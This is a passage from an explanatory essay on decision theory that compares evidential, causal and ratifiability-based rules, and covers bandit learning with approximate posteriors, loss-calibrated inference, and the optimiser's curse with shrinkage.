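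Evil people gain nothing from the sword, so they have no reason to touch it. The retelling is persuasive because it is easy to imagine one of them picking it up and suffering. If good people reason evidentially and pick it up, they all get their 10 and nobody itches. The reader showed that a good person who leaves the sword alone is being reasonable given what she believes. But she still misses out on the 10 because of her rule, and a designer choosing the rule would want to avoid that loss.

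### Using evidence without mistaking it for influence

Demski came to agree that CDT wasn't handling hidden inputs correctly. His own example is an absent-minded football fan who can never remember which team is his favourite. When the fan buys a team's merchandise on impulse, it is almost always his favourite team's. Suppose a shop sells mugs for four teams, the right mug is worth 10 to him and a wrong one −10, and his impulses are right 95% of the time. Under EDT, buying any of the mugs is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, and his impulse breaks the tie. Under CDT, each mug has a 25% chance of being right and is worth −5, so he doesn't buy one.

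Demski concluded that an EDT agent confuses evidence with influence, while a CDT agent discards the evidence along with the influence. In the discussion of *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, he first tried to fix this by scoring each act by its "gain". The agent supposes that it is going to do the act, updates on that, and works out how much worse it would do if it were forced to do the opposite. On Demski's payoffs, smoking has a gain of 10 for a smoke-lover and abstaining has a gain of −10, so the smoke-lover smokes. But on Treutlein's payoffs, a robot that abstains is at most 50% likely to be a smoke-lover, so forcing it to smoke would lower its payoff by at least 40 on average. Abstaining therefore has a gain of at least 40, and smoking has a gain of only 10. Treutlein pointed this out, and Demski agreed that the rule achieved less than he had thought.

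He then proposed a rule that checks whether an act is stable:

a* = argmax E(U | a*, do(a)), over all available acts a

The agent supposes that it will do a*, updates on that as evidence, and asks which act would now have the best effects. If that act is a*, then a* is acceptable. Demski took the idea from correlated equilibrium in game theory, in which an outside source advises each player what to do and every player is content to follow the advice.

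Under this combined rule, the doctor at the clinic treats everyone. If she is about to treat, severe illness is 80% likely, and treating gives a 58% chance of recovery, compared with 40% for withholding, so treating is acceptable. If she is about to withhold, severe illness is 20% likely, and withholding gives a 70% chance, compared with 82% for treating, so withholding is not acceptable.

| What the agent obtains | EDT | CDT | Combined rule |
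|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, patients who recover | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Smoke-lover, Demski's payoffs | about −100 | −90 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover, Treutlein's payoffs | 10 or 0 | 0 | 10 or 0 |
| Football fan | 9 | 0 | 9 or 0 |

In Newcomb's problem, the combined rule still leads an agent to take both boxes. If she is about to take only one box, she is 95% sure that it contains the million, but taking both would get her $1,000 more.

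The entries with two numbers show the rule's main weakness. Buying a mug is acceptable to the fan once he is about to buy it. Buying nothing is also acceptable, because without an impulse to go on he has only a 25% chance of choosing the right mug. The rule gives him no basis for choosing between these options. Even if he buys, he has to rely on his impulse to choose among four acceptable mugs.

Choosing the acceptable act with the highest expected utility would solve both problems in the table, but Demski feared that it would bring back EDT's mistakes. A change to the clinic example confirms this. Suppose the drug now harms mild patients, 80% of whom recover with treatment and 90% without, and the figures for severe patients stay the same. If the doctor is about to treat, treating gives a 56% chance of recovery and withholding gives 42%. If she is about to withhold, withholding gives 78%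 and treating gives 74%. Both acts are therefore acceptable, and the rule picks withholding because 78% is higher than 56%. Withholding scores higher because it is a sign of mild illness. But if she withholds treatment from everyone, only 60% of patients recover, compared with 65% if she treats everyone, as she would under CDT. If she lets the old cue decide, 67% recover, so the cue, like the fan's impulse, is now worth following even though she can't explain it.

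A small change in the formula can undo the repair. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington proposed weighting each outcome by the probability that the act would bring it about, given that the agent does the act. Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, applies this to a smoking lesion problem in which a long life is worth 10, smoking adds 1, and the chance of cancer is 60% for smokers and 20% for others. Smoking brings about the pleasure it adds to either outcome, a long life or a short one, so Edgington's condition excludes neither. Smoking scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and quitting scores 0.8 × 10 = 8, as under EDT. Edgington's own calculation favoured smoking, but Mohajeri shows that it doesn't follow her formula. Her rule evaluates each act on the assumption that the agent does it, whereas Demski's compares both acts under the same assumption.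 For example, if the agent is about to quit, quitting is worth 8 and smoking would be worth 9, so quitting isn't acceptable under Demski's rule.

Sometimes no act is acceptable. In Death in Damascus, whether Tereza is about to stay or flee, she would rather do the other. She could choose at random and ask whether the odds are acceptable. In *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski proved that EDT and CDT allow the same odds if the agent knows them and nothing else influences which act results. Once she knows the odds, she learns nothing more from the act about what led her to choose them. But randomizing also gives up the advantage of the combined rule. A fan who picks a mug by lottery has a 25% chance of getting the right one, because the lottery doesn't depend on his forgotten preference.

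Demski later became less confident that this theorem covers the cases that matter. A problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows why. A program that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. If there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't, the researcher sends a letter that asks for $100 million and explains this rule. Under EDT the program pays, because given the letter, paying means there is no scandal and refusing means there is one. Its average loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. A program that always refuses loses $0.6 million on average.

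Demski's framework can't represent this problem. CDT gives the better result here, but EDT does too if the program chooses its policy before any letter arrives, because it can then compare the two averages.

### Faults that an agent can't see

Good design can't remove every hidden input. A cosmic ray, for example, can strike a computer and change the result of a calculation. Soares and Fallenstein use this possibility to show how an EDT agent can persist in choosing a worse act. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that act A is worth 10 and act B is worth 12. The agent almost always does A. It does B only when radiation has corrupted its memory, which also leads to later errors that lower its total by 50. If it does B, it should therefore expect 12 − 50 = −38, so it keeps doing A. It can't discover this mistake from its record, because only corrupted copies do B. Random trials of B would correct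 the mistake if they were much more common than corruption.

A CDT program does B, because choosing B doesn't corrupt anything. But Demski saw a danger in CDT too. If a program is about to do something bizarre, its designer might want it to infer that it is probably faulty and shut itself down. A CDT program might not draw that inference, because it would judge the bizarre act as if its memory were no more likely than usual to be corrupt.

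The combined rule handles both cases in theory. A program about to do A is probably sound and would do better with B. A program about to do B is probably corrupt, but doing A wouldn't repair it, so B is still better by 2. If a bizarre act strongly signals a fault and shutting down would limit the damage, the bizarre act isn't acceptable. Demski doubted that this would make faulty behaviour rarer, since the fault may also affect how the program applies the rule. He thought designers should instead protect against cosmic rays with redundant memory and repeated calculations.

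### Acting on facts about oneself that one doesn't know

Demski's robots choose using their utility functions, but their belief modules have no access to those functions. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) propose that a decision rule should exploit such situations. A condition is luminous if an agent can always know that it holds when it does. They argue that people's probabilities, utilities and available acts aren't luminous. For example, nobody can reliably feel the difference between a probability of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358.

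Ordinary expected utility can then lead an agent to take bets it is certain to lose. Jane thinks rain is 50% likely but is only 50% sure that this is her probability. Someone offers her a bet that pays her $2 if her probability isn't 50% and costs her $1 if it is. The bet seems to be worth 50 cents, so she takes it. But she is certain to lose $1, because the probability of rain that went into her decision is 50%.

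Isaacs and Levinstein would have her use probabilities conditional on her actual decision situation, D, which consists of her actual probabilities, utilities and available acts. Where acts and states are independent, the rule is

a* = argmax Σ P(w | D) · u(a, w), summing over possible worlds w

They call such a rule self-confident and define self-confident versions of both EDT and CDT. Jane doesn't have to know D, because the rule already takes her probabilities and utilities as inputs and so can also use the fact that she has them.

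Two bets show what this is worth. Suppose Jane's probability of rain is either 60% or 40%, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Each bet costs 25 cents. The rain bet pays $1 if it rains and her probability is 40%, and the dry bet pays $1 if it stays dry and her probability is 60%. If her probability is 60%, the rain bet seems to be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 cents and the dry bet 20, so she buys the rain bet, which can't pay out. If it is 40%, she buys the dry bet, which can't pay out either. In both cases she loses 25 cents, whatever the weather. A self-confident Jane with a probability of 60% values the rain bet at nothing and the dry bet at 40 cents, so she buys the dry bet, which can pay out.

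The same idea resolves both of the robot problems. Given a smoke-lover's actual utility function, the hunter is certain to destroy it. Smoking is then worth −90 and abstaining −100 on Demski's payoffs, and 10 and 0 on Treutlein's. A smoke-lover following either self-confident rule smokes in both problems and loses nothing by it, while the other robots abstain. The football fan benefits too if his utilities record which mug he would enjoy, since he can then use the rule to pick the right one.

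Isaacs and Levinstein also argue that an ordinary agent should want to use a self-confident rule. A theorem by I. J. Good implies that an agent expects to choose at least as well by conditioning her probabilities on whichever fact is true as by keeping her present ones. The theorem assumes that her acts are independent of the states she is uncertain about, which isn't so in the robot problems. EDT agents will sometimes pay to avoid information. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the conditional probabilities are more accurate in expectation, so a theory that recommends using the present ones instead is at fault. The theorem also applies only to a particular set of probabilities, so an agent unsure which set is hers can't always conclude that conditioning "her probabilities, whatever they are" would help. The robots' payoffs are better evidence for the rule in those problems than the theorem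 is.

An obvious objection is that such a rule gives no guidance. A self-confident agent would bet her life for a nickel that she is in the exact decision situation she is in, even though she may well expect to lose the bet and die. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that someone who doesn't know her own probabilities can't be sure what ordinary EDT or CDT requires of her either. Sometimes the self-confident rule is even easier to follow. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he thinks that only a psychopath would press it, and he isn't sure whether he wants psychopaths dead. If he does, that is strong evidence that he is a psychopath and that pressing the button would kill him. If he doesn't, he has no reason to press it. He can therefore see that the self-confident version of CDT tells him not to press, without finding out what he wants.

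The complaint matters less to a designer. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine building a robot, Hal, that can never be certain of its own probabilities or utilities. Its builder can still choose how Hal turns them into acts, and so can make Hal act as if it knew them. One could ask why Hal shouldn't also act as if it knew its exact height. They reply that decision theory normally takes only probabilities, utilities and available acts as inputs, but that a builder who can make Hal's choices depend on its height may have good reason to do so.

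This reply also explains why their rule doesn't help the doctor. The cue that sways her isn't one of her probabilities, utilities or available acts, so conditioning on those doesn't remove the correlation between treatment and severity. Under self-confident EDT, she still withholds treatment. Even for inputs the rule does cover, an agent has to know what is likely to be true of agents with its probabilities and utilities. The robots know this because they know whom the hunter destroys. An agent whose probabilities are rough approximations may be unable to estimate it reliably.

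## Comparing rules that work from an approximate posterior

Suppose the doctor can see everything that influences her choice. EDT and CDT then imply the same choice, but she may only have time to compute a rough posterior. The harm from this approximation depends on how she turns probabilities into a choice, especially if she makes the same choice many times and learns from the results.

### Learning while choosing

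In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. For example, a doctor might choose between two drugs for each of a long series of similar patients with the same illness. Drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B cures 50%, but she doesn't know this. Each time she gives B, she loses 0.1 recoveries on average compared with giving A, and her regret is the sum of these losses.

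If she keeps giving B to a fixed share of patients, her regret is linear, so it doubles when the number of patients doubles. If that share shrinks towards zero, her regret is sublinear. The best any method can achieve across all such problems is logarithmic regret, which grows by about the same amount each time the number of patients doubles. For these two drugs, the leading term of the best achievable regret is about 56 recoveries over 100,000 patients.

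A perfect reasoner would compare complete plans for the whole series and allow for what it would learn from each result. This usually takes too much computation, so agents use simpler rules:

- **Posterior mean.** The doctor gives the drug with the higher expected cure rate. This maximises expected utility for the current patient but ignores the value of learning.
- **Thompson sampling.** She draws one possible cure rate for each drug at random from its posterior and gives the drug with the higher draw. Like the doctor who recalled one past patient, she acts on a single sample, but here the randomness is useful because it makes her try drugs that might be better.
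- **Bayesian upper-confidence rule.** She ranks the drugs by a high quantile of the posterior. For patient number t, this could be the cure rate that the drug has only a 1/t chance of exceeding. A drug she knows little about can rank high because its cure rate might be high.

With exact posteriors, Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence rule both achieve logarithmic regret in this problem, but choosing by posterior mean can fail badly. Suppose the doctor initially considers every cure rate equally likely for both drugs, and tries A first. If the patient doesn't recover, which happens 40% of the time, her estimate for A falls to one third and she switches to B. Her estimate for B then has a 38% chance of never falling as low as one third, and if it never does, she never gives A again. So if she starts with A, she has at least a 15% chance of settling on the worse drug almost at once, which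 would mean about 10,000 fewer recoveries over 100,000 patients.

### Ways of approximating and measuring the error

Variational inference replaces the exact posterior p with the closest member of a family of simpler distributions. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) gives the usual definition:

q* = argmin KL(q, p), over all distributions q in the family

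The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q, p), is the average of log(q/p) over values drawn from q, and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A common "mean-field" family treats all the unknown quantities as independent, even if the data link them. If the family contained only single points, the result would be roughly the best estimate that ordinary machine-learning training produces. The doctor would then have one number for each drug and no uncertainty, so she would give the drug with the higher number under all three rules.

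Sampling methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo start from a guess and take many partly random steps. In the long run, the steps visit each value in proportion to its posterior probability, but an agent that stops early samples from a somewhat different distribution.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. KL(q, p) is large if the approximation gives probability to something that the posterior nearly rules out. An approximation that minimises it tends to fit the posterior's main peak and understate the uncertainty. KL(p, q) is large if the approximation nearly rules out something that the posterior allows, so minimising it tends to produce a broader distribution. Another method, expectation propagation, aims at this second kind of fit. Both measures belong to a family called α-divergences:

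D_α(p, q) = (1 − ∫ p^α q^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

As α approaches 0 this becomes KL(q, p), and as α approaches 1 it becomes KL(p, q).

### One error, three results

Suppose the doctor has plenty of data on both drugs, but her approximation always assigns 1% probability to B curing everybody. This flaw is made up, and the approximation is otherwise accurate. KL(p, q) is then only about 0.01, but KL(q, p) is infinite, because a single failure with B makes a 100% cure rate impossible.

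With Thompson sampling, she draws a cure rate of 100% for B for about one patient in a hundred and gives that patient the wrong drug. Over 100,000 patients, this leads to about 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 fewer recoveries. Under the upper-confidence rule with the 1 − 1/t quantile, the flaw makes no difference for the first hundred patients. After that, the quantile falls within the top 1% of B's distribution, so B always scores 100%. A always scores lower, so she gives everyone B, and about 10,000 fewer patients recover. If she chooses by posterior mean, she expects B to cure 0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 100% = 50.5% of patients, still well below A's 60%, so she chooses A and loses no recoveries.

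The results depend on the size of the flaw. This table shows the recoveries lost to the flaw alone over 100,000 patients, assuming she already knows both drugs well.

| Share of B's probability on a 100% cure rate | Thompson sampling | 1 − 1/t quantile | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | about 10,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | about 10,000 | 0 |
| 25% | 2,500 | about 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/√t, shrinking with each patient | 63 | about 10,000 | about 2 |

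The loss from Thompson sampling grows in proportion to the misplaced share of the posterior. Choosing by posterior mean causes no loss until that share passes 20%, when B's expected cure rate overtakes A's and every patient gets the wrong drug. The upper-confidence rule is the most fragile because it depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where approximations are often least accurate. The rule uses an ever smaller part of the tail, so the misplaced share has to fall below 1/t for the rule to recover, and shrinking as 1/√t is too slow.

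The doctor could ignore exploration only after she had learned about both drugs, so her case doesn't support choosing by posterior mean in general. An agent could use Thompson sampling at first and switch to the posterior mean later, but it would have to use the same flawed approximation to judge when its estimates were good enough.

### How small errors can cause large regret

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that an arbitrarily small error can cause linear regret. One of their constructions resembles the flaw above. It takes a fixed proportion of the probability that the better arm is optimal and adds it to the probability that the worse arm is. If the gap between the arms is Δ and KL(p, q) may be as large as ε, an agent using Thompson sampling can lose at least Δ(1 − e^(−ε)) per round. With a gap of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, this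 comes to 99.5 over 100,000 rounds.

Keeping KL(q, p) small instead allows a different failure. Suppose the doctor starts 99% sure that B is the better drug, and believes that the difference between the drugs is independent of B's cure rate. Her approximation drops the remaining 1%, so KL(q, p) is −ln 0.99, again about 0.01. She now gives everyone B and learns nothing about A. The exact posterior therefore stays at 99% and the error never grows, but she loses 10,000 recoveries.

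All three rules fail here because B is better in every possibility the approximation keeps. With the exact posterior, Thompson sampling would have made her give A to about one patient in a hundred at first, and she would gradually have corrected her beliefs using the results. But a very small approximation error can do this much harm only if her prior is very misleading. If she had started out undecided between the drugs, dropping every possibility in which A is better would have made KL(q, p) about 0.69.

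Phan and colleagues show that forced exploration can repair this second failure. In each round, the agent ignores its approximation with a small probability and picks an arm at random. This probability shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the agent tries every arm infinitely often. Regret is then sublinear if, for some α ≤ 0, the α-divergence stays below a constant, however large. The exact posterior eventually puts nearly all its probability on the arm that is actually best, and an approximation that meets this condition must do the same. Forced exploration doesn't help with the 1% flaw, where the doctor already has plenty of data on both drugs.

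The guarantee concerns the long run, so it may not help an agent for a long time. With an exploration probability of 1/t, the doctor makes only about 12 random choices in 100,000. About six patients get A, too few to tell a 60% cure rate from 50%. With a probability of 1/√t, the doctor would randomly give A to about 316 patients and B to as many, losing at most 32 recoveries.

These theorems show only what can happen in the worst case, but simulations by Phan and colleagues provide some evidence that the approximations people use also behave this way. They gave an agent two arms with average payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that wrongly favoured the worse arm, then made its posterior either 4.5 or 0.3 times its proper width. Over 1,000 runs of 100 rounds, both errors led to more regret than exact Thompson sampling. The agent with the wide posterior explored too much, and the one with the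 narrow posterior mostly stayed with the worse arm.

Another simulation used 50 arms, 3,000 rounds and two common approximations: mean-field variational inference and ensemble sampling, in which the agent keeps several models (here five) and picks one at random each round. Forced exploration reduced the regret of both. To find out why, Phan and colleagues let each approximation choose from a posterior based on data that exact Thompson sampling had gathered, and its regret fell substantially. When exact sampling used data gathered by the approximations, it did about as badly as they did. Much of the approximations' regret therefore came from information the agent had failed to collect. By contrast, swapping the data made little difference for the overly wide posterior in the two-arm simulation.

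An agent that makes a single choice can't suffer this kind of harm. A narrow approximation with the right mean would often have been good enough for the doctor in the earlier examples who had five minutes and one patient.

### When an approximation is good enough

*On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) examines how fast the approximation error must shrink for regret to stay logarithmic. In its worst-case example, the arms have average payoffs of 1 and 0, and the approximation places a share 1/n^k of the worse arm's probability on a payoff of 2, where n is the number of observations. Regret over T rounds then grows at least as fast as T^(1−k), which is the square root of T when k is 1/2. Regret can stay logarithmic in this example only if the error shrinks about as fast as 1/n.

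They then showed that a practical method, Langevin sampling, can achieve logarithmic regret. It moves a guess towards more probable values and adds random noise at each step. The agent starts each round's sampling from the previous round's result. Because one new observation changes the posterior only slightly, a fixed number of steps per round is enough, even after millions of rounds. If the agent started afresh each round, the number of steps needed would grow slowly with the amount of data. Each step can also use a fixed-size random selection of the data.

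The proof requires posteriors with a single peak and thin tails. Mazumdar and colleagues also have the agent widen the spread of its samples, even when the posterior is exact, so that a good arm with unlucky early results gets another chance. A posterior that is too wide can therefore be better for their guarantee than an accurate one.

*Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) gives a newer analysis of this approach, with regret bounds for a particular set of arms and for the worst possible set. The worst-case argument treats nearly optimal arms separately from the others. An agent may keep choosing nearly optimal arms for a long time, but each such choice adds little regret.

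The error of a variational method may never shrink to zero, however long the method runs. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proves that a modified upper-confidence rule can still have logarithmic regret with a constant error. The proof covers arms that pay 1 or 0, and requires two α-divergences between the approximation and the posterior to stay below some constant. The divergence with α above 1 limits how much probability the approximation can add where the posterior has little, and the one with α below 0 limits how much it can remove. The constant can be any size, though a larger one allows more regret.

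The condition becomes more demanding as data come in, because the exact posterior for each arm narrows around its true average, and an approximation that stays within a fixed distance of it in both directions has to narrow too. The 1% flaw eventually breaks the condition with α above 1, because the posterior probability that B cures nearly everyone approaches zero while the approximation keeps 1% there. Dropping every possibility in which A is better breaks the condition with α below 0. Huang and colleagues construct further worst cases in which Thompson sampling and upper-confidence rules can still have linear regret when only one of the divergences is limited.

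Their rule uses a different quantile because the approximation may have shifted the original one. If the divergence with an α of −1 stays below a constant, a value with a 1/t chance of being too low under the approximation could have a true chance as high as a constant times 1/√t. The agent would then explore too little. A more extreme quantile, such as 1 − 1/t², can correct for this and keep regret logarithmic. In the two-drug example, however, it would make matters worse, because the 1% flaw would dominate after ten patients instead of a hundred. The right adjustment therefore depends on the kind of error the agent is likely to have.

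Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, extended this work to problems where the best choice depends on the case, as when patients differ in age and medical history. They assume that the expected payoff is a weighted sum of d features. With exact posteriors, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the known regret bound for Thompson sampling grows as d^(3/2)√T, while the bound for their upper-confidence rule grows as d√T. With 16 features, the upper-confidence bound is therefore four times lower, constants aside. If two α-divergences stay below a constant, both rules keep these growth rates but with larger constants. Approximate inference therefore needn't change how regret grows, though the larger constants may still matter in a trial with a few hundred patients.

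A 2026 result about searching for the maximum of an unknown function helps explain what exactness contributes. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* considers an agent that draws a model g of the true function f and picks the point x where g is highest. If the true maximum is at x*, its regret is

f(x*) − f(x) = [f(x*) − g(x)] + [g(x) − f(x)]

The first bracket is the difference between the true maximum and the maximum in the sampled model. With exact Thompson sampling, it is zero on average because f and g have the same posterior distribution. The second bracket is the sampled model's error at the point the agent is about to try, so experience tends to reduce it. With an approximate posterior, the first bracket may not average to zero. If the model is too pessimistic about the best point, the agent may never try it and so never discover the mistake.

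Phan and colleagues left open whether an agent that can't compute exact posteriors should use approximate Thompson sampling or a bandit method that doesn't need a posterior. The later guarantees make approximate Thompson sampling more attractive, but an agent usually can't check whether their conditions hold, because measuring the distance to the exact posterior requires knowing something about the posterior it couldn't compute.

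### Fitting the approximation to the decision

A designer can also keep the decision rule and change which errors the approximation is designed to avoid. In the earlier example of the clinic where the drug has side effects, treatment is worthwhile only if severe illness is more than 50% likely. If the exact posterior is 45%, an approximation of 55% has a KL(q, p) of only 0.02 but leads the doctor to treat when she shouldn't. An approximation of 5% has a KL(q, p) about twenty times larger, yet it leads her to the right choice, which is not to treat.

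Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (2011), proposed judging approximations by the decisions they produce. If R_p(a) is the expected loss of act a under the exact posterior p, and a_q is the best act according to q, then the error of q is

d(p, q) = R_p(a_q) − R_p(a_p)

The expected regret from acting on an approximate posterior is calculated under the exact posterior. An approximation is called loss-calibrated if it aims to reduce this regret.

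They give the example of an operator who must decide whether to shut down a nuclear power plant that may be overheating. The posterior for its temperature has a large peak in the safe range and a small one near the critical temperature, but the operator approximates it with a single bell curve. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a shutdown has a loss of 1, a meltdown has a loss of 100, and the exact probability of a meltdown is 5%. Running the plant then has an expected loss of 5, so the operator should shut it down. A curve that minimises KL(q, p) fits the large peak and gives a meltdown almost no probability. One that minimises KL(p, q) is wider, but might still put the risk at only 0.5%. In both cases the operator would keep the plant running, with an expected regret of 4. Any curve that puts the risk above 1% leads to a shutdown and has zero expected regret, even if it fits the rest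 of the temperature range poorly.

Computing this regret requires the exact posterior, which an operator who needs an approximation doesn't have. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues developed an algorithm that works around this by alternating between two steps. It starts with a provisional decision and fits an approximation to the posterior, giving more weight to states in which that decision turns out well. It then chooses the best decision under the new approximation, and repeats both steps until the decision stops changing. The weighting may reinforce a poor first decision, so the algorithm can settle on a decision that isn't the best.

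The first test was small, and the gains were modest. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues generated 100 artificial classification datasets with 15 labelled examples each, and varied the cost of a false positive while the cost of a false negative stayed at 1. On their scale, 0 means deciding as well as the exact posterior allows and 1 means always choosing the opposite. These are the results for test cases from the same range as the training examples:

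| Cost of a false positive | Ordinary approximation | Loss-calibrated version | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.38 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |
| 0.19 | 0.0099 | 0.0084 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.1891 | 0.1890 | 0.0033 |

The ordinary Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at the posterior's peak. Loss calibration improved it a little when the losses were unequal, but expectation propagation did better without using the losses. When a better general approximation is feasible, it may help more than fitting a poor one to the decision.

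Later work tried to combine the two advantages. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) builds the loss into expectation propagation, as Lacoste-Julien and colleagues had suggested. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) extends loss calibration to decisions with a continuous range of results, and adjusts an ordinary variational approximation only slightly so that it still describes the posterior well. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) corrects the predictions after inference, so it works with any kind of approximation.

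Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, shows that the best approximation can depend on the task even when a general measure of error, KL(q, p), strongly favours one. His example has four unknown quantities in two pairs, one pair correlated at 0.70 and the other at 0.35. Each approximation can represent at most one of these correlations. Keeping the stronger one gives a KL(q, p) of 0.0743, and keeping the weaker one gives 0.6241. If the task is to estimate the variance of the weaker pair's total, scaled so that the right answer is 1.35, the approximation that keeps only the stronger correlation gives 1, a squared error of 0.1225. The approximation that keeps only the weaker correlation gives exactly 1.35, despite its much larger KL(q, p).

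An approximation can also lead to the right act for the wrong reason. Plummer shows that an approximation with no correlations can sometimes give the right estimate by misstating a variance instead. The misstated variance doesn't harm that estimate, but it may cause mistakes elsewhere.

Plummer's framework also measures how far an approximation would have to move before the decision changed. In the clinic, an estimate of 55% is only 0.005 away from the 50% threshold in KL divergence, while an estimate of 5% is 0.83 away. The doctor can calculate these distances without knowing the exact posterior. She can use them to judge when a small error could matter and more computation might be worthwhile, but not to determine whether her estimate is on the right side of the threshold.

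A designer who can evaluate the prior and the likelihood can also draw values from the approximation and reweight them. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method, called importance sampling, to correct a variational approximation before estimating the risks of a decision. A draw gets more weight if the approximation produces it less often than the posterior would. In the two-drug example, this removes the 1% flaw completely, because draws in which a drug cures everybody get a weight of zero once that drug has failed. But reweighting can't restore a possibility that the approximation never produces, so it wouldn't help the doctor whose approximation had dropped every case in which A is better.

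Fitting an approximation to a decision also changes what its probabilities mean. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) distinguishes a belief posterior, which describes what an agent thinks is true, from a decision posterior, which is a randomised rule for choosing after seeing the data. Some conclusions that follow from a belief posterior don't follow from a decision posterior. The doctor's figure of 5% is good enough for deciding whether to treat at a threshold of 50%, but she shouldn't tell the patient that severe illness is 5% likely or reuse the figure for other decisions. Suppose a new version of the drug has milder side effects, equivalent to a 12-point loss in the chance of recovery instead of a 15-point loss. Treatment is then worthwhile when the probability of severe illness is above 20%. The exact posterior is 45%, so she should now treat, but she would withhold the drug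 if she relied on the old figure.

One remedy is to require accuracy for a range of decisions. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) calls estimates decision-calibrated if they predict losses accurately across a chosen set of loss functions and decision rules. The doctor's designer could include both versions of the drug in that set. This is easier than approximating the whole posterior well, but the designer still has to foresee which decisions the doctor will face.

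## Comparing optimising and simple rules when estimates are noisy

A doctor may have a correct model and enough time to compute with it, but have seen too few patients to estimate the model's parameters accurately. Random errors in her estimates would average out if she used all the estimates equally, but a rule that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one she has overestimated. A simpler rule that relies on fewer estimates can then do better, even though it would do worse if the estimates were exact. This can happen even if computation takes no time or effort, so this argument for simplicity differs from the one in resource-rational analysis.

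### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and an agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With four options it expects 1.03, and with ten it expects 1.54. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

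Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the curse is general. The option that looks best has at least as high an estimate as the option that is best, and at most as high a true value, so its error (the estimate minus the true value) is at least as large. The error for the option that is best averages zero, because its estimate played no part in singling it out. The average error for the option that looks best therefore can't be negative.

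The curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave this overestimate as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed. The curse also weakens if the errors are positively correlated, as when every estimate relies on the same uncertain forecast.

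An agent can overestimate an option and still choose well, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In the first example, the agent has no regret whichever option it picks, because all three are worthless. The overestimate does harm if the agent uses it to decide whether any option is worth its price. It can also lead to a bad choice if some estimates are noisier than others.

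Suppose the doctor has an established drug that she knows cures 60% of patients, and nine new drugs that she has each tried on ten patients. All nine really cure 50%. There is an 82% chance that at least one of them cured seven or more of its ten patients. If she gives everyone the drug with the best record, she will probably abandon the established one, and on average she will lose about eight recoveries per hundred patients compared with keeping it.

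### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior. If true values are normally distributed around m with standard deviation τ, and an estimate v has an error with standard deviation σ, the posterior mean is

m + (v − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This is called shrinkage because it moves every estimate towards m, and noisier estimates move further. Suppose ten options have true values that vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The highest estimate is then about 2.18 above m on average. Shrinkage halves that to 1.09, which matches the average true value of the option chosen. Choosing by posterior means introduces no new bias, because each posterior mean is already the average true value given everything the agent has seen.

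Shrinkage leaves the order of the estimates unchanged when they are all equally noisy and share a prior. Otherwise, it can reverse the order. If the doctor believes that new drugs' cure rates centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, she estimates a cure rate of only about 55% even for a drug that cured all ten of its patients, so she keeps the established drug. If she believes the standard deviation is 15 points, she switches to any drug that cured eight or more. At least one of the nine useless drugs will cure eight or more about 40% of the time.

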